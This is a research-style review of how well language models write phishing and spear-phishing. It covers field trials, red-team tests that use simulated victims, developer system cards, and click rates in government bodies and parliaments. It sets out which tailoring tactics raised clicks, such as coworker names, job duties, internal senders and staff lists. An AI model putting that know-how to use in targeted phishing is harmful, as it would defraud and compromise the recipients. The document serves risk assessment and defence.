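A year before the tie, phishing emails written by people had clearly outperformed GPT-4's. In the 2023 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 112 recruits each received one of four versions of an email offering a gift card from a coffee chain. The version that people wrote with Vishwanath's guidelines drew clicks from 69% of its recipients, compared with 30% for GPT-4's version and 19% for an existing phishing email used as the control. With about 28 people in each group, the intervals are roughly 50% to 83% for the human version and 16% to 49% for GPT-4's. Because these don't overlap, luck in the assignment is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

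Sources report this experiment's click rates differently. The paper gives ranges, such as 69% to 79% for the human version and 30% to 44% for GPT-4's. The lower figure includes everyone, while the upper one excludes the 35 people who neither clicked nor answered the researchers' later questions, on the assumption that they seldom read their email. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* gives 74% and 37%, which are the midpoints of the ranges and not rates measured in any group.

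GPT-4's email did worse than the human version partly because the researchers, after trying several prompts, settled on one that was a single sentence long. The resulting email did not mention the recipients' university, while the human version had the university's name and a logo. In a fourth version, the researchers applied the guidelines to GPT-4's draft. That email drew clicks from 43% of all its recipients, or 81% of the active ones.

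Those two figures differ so much because nearly half of the people in that group were inactive, compared with about one in eight in the group that got the human version. The combined email may have landed in more spam folders, or its group may by chance have included more people who ignore their email. The guidelines either closed the gap completely or left most of it open, depending on which figure one uses.

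By 2024, the team had built those guidelines into the tool's instructions and spent a good deal of time testing them. The tool also gave the model a profile of each recipient. "Fully automated" therefore describes only how the finished tool produced emails, since a phishing expert had helped design it. The improvement between the two experiments came partly from a better model and partly from people who had learned how to use one. The experiments cannot separate these effects, because the model, instructions and lure all changed at once.

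In both years, the human experts wrote one email for their whole group. That was enough to tie with the model in 2024 because the recruits were alike, and nearly anyone at a university might want to join an interdisciplinary research project. The tie therefore compares emails that a model wrote for each person with a single email that experts wrote for everyone. An expert who had researched each person might have beaten the model.

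The Braunschweig study supports that. Its human writer researched each recipient, competed against a far weaker model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and won by more than two to one. The staff there were also more varied than the recruits and had not signed up to take part, so they had less reason to click on a message that did not quite fit them.

In the 2024 survey, about 40% of respondents who had received a machine-written email said that its personal details had made them trust it, compared with about 20% of those who had received the expert's email. The model's research on each recipient evidently helped win trust. The expert compensated in other ways, such as by naming a well-known university and giving an application deadline.

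### The same brief for both writers

A fairer test of writing alone gives the model and the human writer the same task. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) did this with 9,129 employees of a large public university in the United States. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from the same briefs, and each employee received one of the six.

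All six emails appeared to come from inside the university, as if the attacker had already taken over a colleague's account. In the first scenario, a supervisor asks for information about professional development. In the second, the university takes reservations for glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse. In the third, an unfamiliar colleague offers remote work. The emails bypassed the university's filters. The university's security team recorded who clicked the link and who then typed something into the linked page, which is listed in the table as credential entry. The percentages are shares of emails sent.

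| Scenario | Writer | Sent | Click rate | Credential entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Professional | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Professional | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Professional | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
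| All three | Professional | 4,652 | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All three | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

Overall, GPT-4's click rate was 1.11 times the professional's, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.25. GPT-4's lead came entirely from the eclipse scenario. Without it, the click rates were 13.1% for the professional and 13.0% for GPT-4.

In the eclipse scenario, GPT-4's email did 1.55 times as well as the professional's (interval 1.2 to 2.0) and collected more credentials, 62 against 40. With three thousand recipients, there is little doubt that GPT-4's email was better. But each side wrote only one email about the eclipse, so we can't know whether GPT-4 would win again with a different event or a second draft.

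The gap in clicks looks largest among recipients who supervise other staff. In that group, 17.6% (40 people) clicked on GPT-4's eclipse email and 9.8% (22) on the professional's. Credential entry was much closer, at 6.6% (15 people) and 5.3% (12). These cases are too few to show that the extra clicks were worthless to an attacker. Among all staff, about 44% of those who clicked went on to enter credentials, whether GPT-4 or the professional had written the email. Clicks probably exaggerated GPT-4's advantage among supervisors, but the numbers are too small to estimate by how much.

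After GPT-4 and the professional had written their drafts, the researchers adjusted the human emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personal detail and urgency. This made the comparison of wording cleaner, but it put the professional at a disadvantage by removing some of a con artist's contribution, since choosing the angle is a large part of the skill. Neither writer researched the individual recipients, so the study tested persuasive writing more than spear-phishing.

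The scenario mattered far more than the writer. The supervisor's request drew 4.6 times as many clicks per email as the job offer, while the largest difference between the two writers was a factor of 1.55. Half of the people who clicked on the supervisor's request went on to enter their credentials, compared with fewer than a quarter for the job offer. In a questionnaire, 34 of the people who had entered data rated their reasons on a scale of 1 to 5. Trust in the internal address averaged 4.77 and urgency 3.43. This was a small, self-selected group, but their answers agree with the click rates.

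Better prose can help an attacker only to a limited extent. A town hall's website may reveal who the planning clerk's manager is, and any competent writer can produce a plausible request from that manager, but a language model does not give the attacker access to the manager's account.

### Whether newer models have pulled ahead

The longest series of comparisons comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares AI-written emails with emails by Hoxhunt's own specialists, measuring the share of users who clicked in simulated attacks on its customers' employees.

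| Round | AI | Human specialists | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | about 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

Hoxhunt adds the 31% deficit to the 24% lead and calls this a 55% improvement. But the AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. The AI overtook the specialists because their click rate had nearly halved. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the rates across those years because it changed the method. In 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote from a single prompt. In the later rounds, an automated agent had each recipient's role and country, and Hoxhunt kept refining the agent.

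The last two rounds, each with 70,000 emails from the agent, are more comparable with each other. From the first to the second, the agent's click rate rose by about a third, while the specialists' barely changed. In November 2024, the agent already did better than the specialists against novices, but the specialists still did better against people with more than six months of training. By March 2025, the agent matched or beat the specialists at every level of experience.

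There are good reasons to discount the size of that lead. Hoxhunt advertises the agent as a product on the page that reports the result. It says how many emails the agent sent but not how many the specialists sent in those rounds, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval for the difference. The agent and the specialists also used different lures. One of the agent's two tasks was to improve attacks that people had already written, so some of the clicks credited to AI came from emails based on human ideas. An attacker can also give a model old phishing emails to work from, but the result then measures a model using human material, so the 24% can't be treated as the model's own lead over people.

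More recently, Hoxhunt found that AI-generated emails rose from under 5% of reported attacks for most of 2025 to a peak of 56% in December, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026). These figures measure how widely attackers use AI, not whether it makes phishing more effective. Attackers may use it to save time even if it brings no extra clicks.

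All these comparisons used models that are now well behind the best. The journal version of the 101-person trial appeared in February 2026, but its emails date from 2024, and Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4. A current model with good instructions should at least match a competent professional, and anyone who expects people to do better now has the burden of proof.

It is harder to say how far ahead of skilled writers a model could get. When the sender and the story were fixed, GPT-4 and a professional drew almost the same number of clicks in two scenarios out of three, which suggests that better wording alone would add little. There is more room for improvement in choosing a different sender and story for each recipient, which the human expert of 2024 did not attempt. Better models can research people more thoroughly and make these choices more cleverly. A skilled person can do that too,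 in half an hour per target, so a model would still mainly save time for an attacker who already has such a person, while an attacker who doesn't would also get more recipients to click.

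## Red-team tests and surveys without real victims

Field experiments on phishing take so long that the models used are usually out of date by the time the results appear. The models in the Braunschweig trial were at least nineteen months old when the final paper came out. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an answer within weeks and can't test the model by sending fraudulent emails to a parliament.

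Developers therefore rely on red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers without attacking anyone. A second model may play the victim, or a model or person may grade the message. Academic researchers also survey people about what they would do with an email. These methods can help show which of two messages or models is more persuasive, but they cannot measure a click rate. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have recently rated their models mostly on results for skills other than phishing.

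### A model in the victim's place

Meta tested its Llama 3 models on simulated victims in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). A language model invented the victims, giving each an occupation, interests and a cultural background. A model then played the victim in a conversation with the model under test, which tried to win the victim's trust and get it to install malware or reveal company secrets. Five models each went through 250 test cases, and a language model scored the results. Meta used versions of Llama without safety training so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

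Four people also graded a sample of ten cases per model, without knowing which model was which, on a scale from 1 (very poor persuasion) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Meta's largest model, Llama 3 405B, averaged 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B averaged 1.53. The human grades and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

This check covered only the judge. The graders agreed with it about how persuasive the attacker sounded, but they were reading conversations in which a model played the victim. A real employee might have reacted differently, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, Llama 3 70B served as both victim and judge. It was also one of the five contestants, and the judge ranked it third, ahead of the 405B model, which is nearly six times as large. The 70B model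 may really have done better than the 405B model, but its own grading is poor evidence of that.

A simulated victim also processes every word of a message, always answers and faces no consequences for a mistake, whereas the planning clerk reads her email between phone calls, deletes some of it unread and could get into trouble. These differences could make the model easier to fool than she is. But models are trained on a great deal of advice about phishing, which could make them harder to fool. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on which model is used as the victim.

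Meta concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. The test is better evidence for that comparison than for any estimate of clicks, because all five models faced the same kind of victim. But it included no human writer or generic email as a baseline, so it could not measure the models' uplift over either.

For hacking, Meta did measure uplift in people. In the same paper, 62 employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a model and another hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B. The novices among them completed 22% more stages with the model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

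### Tests in recent system cards

Developers publish their safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has no test of phishing skill. Its closest test is a word game called MakeMeSay, in which a model has fifteen turns to manipulate another model into saying a codeword. The first model may not use the codeword itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, while the earlier Grok 4 won 13%. xAI took the poor result on such a simple test as a sign that the model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk.

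Grok 4.20 also lied less often than Grok 4 in a separate honesty test, in 27% of cases compared with 43%. It may have lost more games because its training had made it less inclined to deceive. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well it could write a phishing email.

Other tests measure whether a model agrees to help an attacker. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a refusal test that includes requests for social-engineering attacks, a category that covers phishing. On AgentHarm, a public set of openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 30%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud. Refusals matter as long as the developer controls access to the model, but they don't show how effective the emails would be if the model complied.

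The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no entry for phishing, but the card reports a test in which the model ran an influence campaign on its own. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test seemed to have become too easy to be informative.

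xAI treated a low score against a simulated target as reassuring, while Anthropic treated a high score as inconclusive. Both readings are defensible, because failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. But if developers trust these tests only when the score is low, the tests can never raise a risk rating.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack from start to finish. Neither criterion requires skill at phishing, though phishing could be a step in such an attack.

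The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only one trial with people. In that trial, run by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, some with a model and some without. The comparison listed no trial for Meta, so it evidently did not count the hacking study.

### Strangers as graders

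Grading the emails alone takes less work than simulating a conversation. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five older models write 17,916 phishing emails to 200 Instagram users, based on the users' public posts, but sent none of them. Posts beyond the first ten to fifteen per person added little new information.

For each email, three models that had not written it judged whether it had each of eight qualities. They rated 99.7% of GPT-4's emails and 78.5% of Llama 3.3's as persuasive, compared with 32.7% of a set of real phishing emails. In a check of 150 emails, the models agreed with human annotators on 1,173 of 1,200 judgments.

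That agreement shows that a model can apply a checklist much as a person would, but not that the checklist predicts clicks. Heiding and colleagues' automated emails got clicks from 54% of recruits, while the tailored emails in Braunschweig got clicks from about 10% of recipients. If nearly every email GPT-4 writes counts as persuasive, the label can't be used to tell which ones would work.

The real phishing emails were also a weak baseline. They came from a database of reported phishing, so someone had presumably recognized many of them as phishing. The grading models classed 66% of the sampled emails as spear-phishing, which the researchers had defined as targeted and personalized, but found personalization in only 8.6% of the same emails. Most of the baseline must have been closer to generic phishing.

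Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues then asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The model-written phishing emails averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. Each person also rated two genuine business emails from the Enron collection, which averaged 3.11 among the people who saw the model-written phishing and 2.83 among the others.

The raters found the models' phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine mail. A real message between colleagues can look odd to an outsider who doesn't know what they are discussing, while a phishing email written from scratch includes the context a reader needs. The scale probably measured how polished and complete an email looks to a stranger rather than whether its recipient would trust it.

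The raters were strangers to the recipient, so they also had no way to spot false details that the recipient would often notice. The generated emails contained 17 to 50 names, such as those of people, places and organizations, and most were invented. Only one or two details came from the recipient's own posts.

### People judging emails written for them

Surveys can avoid that problem by showing people messages about themselves. Francia and colleagues surveyed 180 American workers, who each rated up to eight emails and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. GPT-4o wrote all the emails, so there is no human-written baseline.

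| Facts available to the model | Convincingness, 0 to 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the emails in the last row had a clearly higher rate of people choosing to open the link than those in the first. The coworker's name seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail. In 300 of the last row's 358 emails, a named person mentioned the recipient's coworker, and people chose to open the link in 142 of them (47%). By subtraction, they chose to open it in 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than for emails that used only the workplace. The model had the same facts for both groups, but it also chose the sender, so the emails may have differed in other ways. If the pattern holds, a town hall's staff list is useful to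 an attacker because it shows who works with whom.

The survey also recorded how often workers reported the emails, which a click rate leaves out. They reported about 25% of the workplace-only emails but only 16% of the most detailed ones. If fewer people report an attack, the security team learns of it later.

Much of the same team compared GPT-4 with human writers in a pilot study of text messages, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version August 2026). Each of the 25 participants received twelve messages, six by GPT-4 and six by students, all using facts the participants had supplied. They ranked the messages and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click.

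Of GPT-4's 150 messages, 42 (28.0%) passed that mark, compared with 32 of the students' 150 (21.3%). The 95% interval for the difference of 6.7 percentage points runs from 2.9 points in the students' favor to 16.3 in GPT-4's, so the pilot did not establish that either was better. Judging by the width of that interval, a study would need about a hundred participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large.

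The students were a modest baseline. They had some instruction in phishing but only about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The researchers discarded a third of what they submitted, which raised the average quality of the rest. GPT-4 was given the same short prompts and is now very old, so the result is little guide to how well a current model or a professional con artist would do.

The subject of the message made a clearer difference than the writer did. Messages about the recipient's job passed the mark 38% of the time, compared with 19% for hobbies and 17% for the recipient's social media posts. Fifteen of the 25 participants were affiliated with one university, so the exact figures may not hold for other groups. But the pattern would help someone attacking officials, because officials' duties are usually easier to find than their hobbies.

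### From a stated click to a real one

The 180 workers chose to open the link in 37% of cases, over three times the click rate for tailored emails in Braunschweig, even though they knew the emails were simulated and had just answered questions about phishing. People in that position are more alert than people reading their ordinary mail, which should have lowered the rate.

The two groups differed in many ways, but attention probably explains part of the gap. The survey gave respondents no option to ignore an email, whereas office workers leave some mail unread. Respondents also risked nothing by saying they would open a link. Alertness lowers the stated rate, while forced attention and the lack of consequences raise it. The balance will vary between surveys, so no fixed correction can turn a survey percentage into a click rate.

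Comparisons within a survey are more reliable because the same distortions affect every version of the email. They also point in the same direction as the field results. Tailoring raised clicks by a factor of 1.8 in Braunschweig, and in the survey the most detailed emails did 1.35 times as well as those that used only the workplace. The two factors measure different things, since even the survey's plainest emails named the recipient's employer. The text-message pilot found no clear gap between GPT-4 and human writers, and Bethany and colleagues found none in two of their three scenarios.

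Developers could check simulated victims against real behavior in a similar way. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, for instance, the supervisor's request drew far more clicks than the job offer. If a simulated employee fell for both equally often, it would be a poor guide to how real employees react. Meta's test compared the judge with human graders but not the simulated victim with human victims.

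Public bodies can also run tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented attack. Staff at a town hall might imagine that the clerk has entered her password after receiving an AI-written email, and discover that nobody knows who can lock her account on a Saturday. The exercise tests preparedness, but it cannot measure how much the model helped the attacker, because everyone knows the email is fake and there is no comparison group that receives one written by a person.

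## What has been tested on public servants and elected officials

No published trial appears to have sent spear-phishing written by a language model to serving politicians. Hazell generated emails to British MPs but did not send them. Czybik and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies of model-written phishing and listed no recipients for the four on spear-phishing. Their review leaves out a small trial from Singapore that probably did reach government staff.

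Most of what is known about officials comes from two other sources. Public bodies send simulated phishing to their own employees, and some publish the click rates. Two political scientists sent letters written by GPT-3 to thousands of American state legislators and counted the replies.

### Seventeen people in Singapore

The Singapore team presented its trial at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2021. In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) list contact details for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, but ask readers not to attribute the work to any organisation. According to Entrepreneur, the recipients were more than 200 of the team's colleagues, which would make them government staff.

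A commercial service read each target's LinkedIn profile, tweets and blog posts and produced advice on how to address that person. GPT-3 turned the advice into an email, and the team corrected errors by hand, such as a deadline in one draft that was years in the past.

The trial had two stages. In the first, the AI system and human writers each sent mass phishing messages to 152 people across three exercises. In the second, the AI system sent tailored emails to 17 people who had proved susceptible and tried to collect their passwords. If everyone who clicked on the AI system's messages in the first stage moved on to the second, its click rate in the first stage was 17 of 152, or 11%.

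The human writers did so badly in the first stage that the team dropped spear-phishing from the human side of the trial, so there are no human-written emails to compare with the 17 tailored ones. The 17 recipients were also unusually easy to deceive. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed staff at a large American research university through 17 phishing simulations. Staff who clicked in one simulation had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for everyone else.

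Another limitation is that office insiders produced both kinds of email, according to a news report quoted in *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (Schneier, 2021). They knew what their colleagues would find plausible, which an outside attacker would have to work out. The trial is a precedent for testing tailored, model-written phishing on public servants, but it can't support an estimate of uplift.

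### Click rates inside public bodies

Two of the best-known experiments on government staff took place before language models could write a usable email. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) studied authority and urgency in nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body. Baillon and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment, reportedly in a Dutch ministry. Hydari and colleagues cite the British study as part of the evidence that appeals to authority and urgency can make people comply, but that the effect varies between workplaces. A lure that works in a tax office may therefore fail in a parliament, whether a person or a model writes it.

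Published click rates from other simulations vary enormously. The two universities in the table are there for comparison.

| Recipients | Period | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 1,000 people at the US Department of Homeland Security | Undated | Over 18% of people tested |
| Staff of an American research university | 2016 to 2020 | 12.5% of emails delivered |
| Staff of TU Braunschweig, in earlier exercises | 2024 | 6.0% of emails delivered |
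| Other US government agencies, as cited by the House | Not stated | 6.1% on average |
| US House of Representatives | January to June 2026 | 0.05% of users |

The first figure comes from Defense Daily's *DHS Official*, in which a Homeland Security research director described an internal test. The article is probably old, and the department may have changed a lot since then.

The House Chief Administrative Officer (2026), whose office runs the computer systems of the House of Representatives, reports the last two. A rate of 0.05% means one user in 2,000 clicked. The House has enrolled more than 10,000 staff in a login system designed to resist phishing. At that rate, about five people in a group of that size would have clicked. The click rate for the generic emails in Braunschweig was nearly eighty times higher.

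House staff are probably not that much more careful than everyone else. The office's six cybersecurity webinars in those months drew just over 200 people, too few to explain the result. Staff receive a simulation every month and may have learned to recognise the style. The lures may also have been easy to spot, and the office does not say how difficult they were or who wrote them. The House's security chief seemed concerned in July 2025, when MeriTalk quoted him as saying that "human error is our biggest challenge" and that awareness training was often outdated.

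The German parliament's test was closer to a real attack. Heise's *IT security* describes how the Bundestag secretly sent its members and their staff emails that seemed to come from the parliamentary administration. The emails linked to a page that asked for passwords and other personal information. Many recipients reported the emails or called the IT hotline, while others clicked the link.

The Bundestag published no click rate, and accounts differ on what happened after people clicked. Morales, in *German MPs and their staff fail simple phishing attack test*, writes that several people gave away usernames and passwords. In a letter to members afterwards, the security department asked everyone who clicked, and who may have entered a password, to choose a new one. The letter confirms that people clicked but not that anyone entered a password.

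These rates cannot serve as a common baseline for officials. The highest is about 360 times the lowest, and differences in how hard the lures were to recognize could account for much of that. If a model's emails drew clicks from 10% of a ministry's staff, the model would look harmless compared with the Homeland Security figure and alarming compared with the House's. The model's emails have to be compared with other emails sent to the same people in the same weeks.

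### Letters to 7,000 state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran the largest experiment with model-written mail to politicians. They wanted to know whether someone could distort a legislature's priorities by flooding it with mail from invented constituents, and did not study phishing. They describe the work in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

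Student assistants wrote letters for and against liberal and conservative positions on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3 then generated new letters based on theirs. A program sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the other half.

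Legislators' offices answered GPT-3's letters slightly less often than human-written ones, by two percentage points overall. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. On education, GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference was within the range of chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four points lower.

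With some 16,000 letters of each kind, chance would rarely shift the overall gap by more than about one point, whatever the reply rate, so GPT-3's letters really were a little less successful. The results for single issues are less certain. If the letters were spread evenly, each issue had about 2,700 of each kind, and chance could shift the gap by two points or more. The three issues with no clear gap may therefore have had a small one.

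Brookings reports the gap but not the reply rates, so the gap's relative size is unclear. A gap of two percentage points would equal 10% of the replies to the students' letters if offices answered 20% of those letters, but only 4% if they answered half.

Some legislators noticed mistakes in the letters. One came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father, and others strayed from the position they were meant to defend. Kreps and Kriner also advised staff to be suspicious of letters with no details about the district. That advice is less useful now, because GPT-3 had only the students' letters to work from, while a current model can look up the district and mention, for example, a hospital closure there. The students were also a modest baseline, since they were writing form-style advocacy letters and not trying to deceive an experienced caseworker.

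For phishing, the experiment is evidence about only one step, getting a reply. An office that replies has treated the sender as a constituent, or at least hasn't bothered to check. Replying is also safe, because many offices answer policy mail with a standard letter, which a staff member can send without trusting the sender. The same person might refuse to open a link from the same address, so a two-point gap in replies can't be converted into a gap in clicks.

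The replies would be more useful to a patient attacker, who could exchange a few harmless messages with an office and later send the link as a known correspondent. No published experiment has measured how much that helps.

ChatGPT has also come out since 2020, and offices have had several years to get used to it. They may now trust polished letters less, including real ones. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how generative AI affects political attitudes and behaviour beyond the persuasive effect of its messages.

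### From university staff to an official's office

The best measurement of tailoring is still the factor of 1.8 from the Braunschweig trial, whose recipients mostly read their own mail. A legislator's inbox usually has several readers, and the assistant who opens a message may have little interest in details meant to flatter the member. But details about the member's work should be persuasive, because assistants spend their days on that work.

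Attackers can also reach a member's account through the member's assistants. After an attack on the British parliament in June 2017, UK Parliament's *Update following cyber attack* (2017) reported 26 compromised users, including six MPs and ten of their staff. Three of the six MPs lost control of their accounts because their mailboxes were linked to those of staff whose passwords the attackers had obtained, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Parliament hack*. The attackers exploited weak passwords and did not need phishing, but phishing a staff member's password would have given them the same access to the linked mailboxes. A trial that tested only members would therefore leave out much of the risk.

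The volume of mail probably matters more than the number of readers. The House of Representatives received 182 million messages in the first half of 2026, about a million a day, and its filter blocked 51 million. If 10,000 people shared the rest, each would receive roughly 70 messages a day. The House Chief Administrative Officer also reports that staff removed 86,754 malicious messages that had passed the filter and been delivered, or nearly nine for each of those 10,000 people. The House's very low click rate in simulations therefore doesn't mean that few attacks reach its inboxes.

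Constituency offices are supposed to read every message, while university employees can leave most messages from strangers unopened. In the university simulations that Hydari and colleagues studied, recipients opened only 35% of the emails for which opening could be tracked. If constituency staff opened every email and were as cautious as the university employees after opening it, their click rate could be nearly three times as high. This is an upper estimate because the people who left the emails unopened may have been the more careful ones, and because tracking misses some emails that people open.

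If officials opened more of their mail, clicks would rise on generic and tailored emails alike, so a higher opening rate is little evidence of how much tailoring helps. That depends on the generic email used for comparison. Unlike a message about a parcel, a plain letter from a supposed constituent doesn't stand out in a legislator's inbox, and GPT-3 could already write one that offices answered. Compared with such a letter, tailoring might help less than it did in Braunschweig.

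Rich public biographies could raise or lower the figure, because nobody knows why the tailored emails in Braunschweig did worst with the best-documented people. This uncertainty hardly matters for most local officials, whose public records are thin.

The university results are least useful for judging attacks on personal phones and accounts, because Braunschweig tested work email, which an institution can filter and monitor. British MPs and officials use WhatsApp and Signal widely, and The Independent reports that the National Cyber Security Centre advised MPs against using informal messaging apps for parliamentary work. *MPs warned over phishing attacks via message apps* (Booth, 2025) describes messages that pretended to come from the app's support team and asked the user to enter a code, click a link or scan a QR code. Such attacks can be dangerous, but a language model adds little to them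 because the same request would work equally well on anyone with the app, without research into the target.

Staff in Washington are in a similar position. Officials may open a suspicious email at home even if they ignored it at work. In *Senate Appropriations Committee Testimony on Enhancing Cybersecurity Support for Senate Staff*, Wong asked the Senate to do more to protect staff's personal devices and accounts. In March 2026, Wong made a similar request for voluntary support for House staff in *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch*.

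Security briefings, which officials get more of than professors do, protect people less than one might expect. At the American university, everyone who clicked a lure immediately saw a training page. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page made people between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time. Pages that appealed to emotion or gave clear instructions for reporting largely removed this effect. The increase was larger when the next lure resembled the last one, which suggests that people had not learned to recognize even the trick they had just fallen for.

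If training works mainly against generic phishing, tailoring should make a larger relative difference to well-briefed officials than to untrained staff. The factor of 1.8 is a sensible starting point for public office staff who handle their own email, but it is little better than a guess for members of parliament.

### Why nobody has run the missing trial

A realistic trial has to deceive its participants. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues ran a survey instead, citing the ethical problems of sending real spear-phishing. Ethics boards can often waive consent if the risk is small, the study would otherwise be impossible and participants learn the truth afterwards. The Braunschweig trial relied on the university's authority over its own systems and on its data protection office and security team.

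Legislators have no employer who can give that permission. In the US House and the British House of Commons, members also hire their own staff. In many countries, an outside researcher who collected their passwords without authorisation could be committing a crime, whatever the purpose. In systems modelled on Westminster, obstructing a member's work can also be contempt of parliament. It is safer to get approval from the institution. In Germany, the commission for information technology of the Bundestag's Council of Elders approved the secret test. Such a body can authorise a test of parliament's systems, but it has no obvious authority over a member's personal phone.

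Covert tests can do harm even when they are lawful. CREST's *Phishing your staff* advises against them because they make employees feel watched and see the security team as an enemy. This can discourage recipients from calling the hotline, which was the defence that worked best in the Bundestag. Warning people in general terms, as Braunschweig did a week ahead, is kinder but probably lowers the click rate.

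A member who clicks may be embarrassed, but an assistant who clicks may lose a job that depends on one person's confidence. Reporting only totals protects people in a university with thousands of employees. In an office of five, colleagues may still be able to work out who clicked, so the totals would have to cover many offices.

More realistic tests may involve more private material. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) presents an invented case in which a university trains a language model on its staff's correspondence, sends them tailored phishing messages and records anonymously who uses a fake login page. Even with anonymous results, the model would have been trained on everyone's mail. In a legislature, that mail includes constituents' personal problems. Constituents submitted more than 135,000 digital privacy release forms to the House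 in six months, covering matters such as tax and immigration. A trial on officials should use only public information, which is what an outside attacker would have anyway.

Even harmless deception takes up public time. At one minute of reading per letter, the Cornell experiment took about 540 hours of legislative work, plus the time staff spent writing replies. A West Virginia delegate told a local columnist about it, and the columnist called for a law in The Inter-Mountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023). The columnist wrongly wrote that AI had generated all the letters, but the complaint about pretend constituents applies equally to the half written by students. A phishing trial would also take up the security team's time, and staff who had just been fooled by an invented constituent might ignore a real one.

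These objections apply most strongly to outsiders. The House already sends its users simulated phishing every month, and two member offices and committees asked for extra rounds. Its security office could randomly assign users to receive either a tailored or a generic email, both written by a model from public information, without deceiving anyone more often than it does now. It already publishes an overall click rate, and publishing a separate rate for each kind of email would reveal nothing about any individual office.

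## From a click to a breach in a thinly staffed institution

Most of the trials measured nothing after the click. An attacker who gets a click still has to turn it into working access and keep that access long enough to use it. The institution has several chances to prevent this, but most require someone to be there to act. At the hypothetical town hall with fifty employees, the only person available may also look after the printers and phones.

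### The chance of at least one click

An attacker who only wants a way in doesn't care which employee makes the mistake. If each of n recipients clicks with probability p, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that everybody leaves the link alone. The table applies this to the click rates per delivered email from Braunschweig, 5.85% for generic emails and 10.39% for emails that small models tailored to comparable people.

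| Recipients | Generic email | Tailored email | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 10.4% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 26% | 42% | 16 |
| 10 | 45% | 67% | 21 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 99.6% | 4.5 |
| 200 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

Tailoring raises the chance of at least one click the most when there are about twelve recipients, where it adds 22 percentage points. In a body of 200, tailoring gets the attacker about 21 clicks instead of 12, but somebody will almost certainly click either way, so a large body should assume that someone already has. A higher click rate therefore matters most for small offices and for individuals whom an attacker has singled out.

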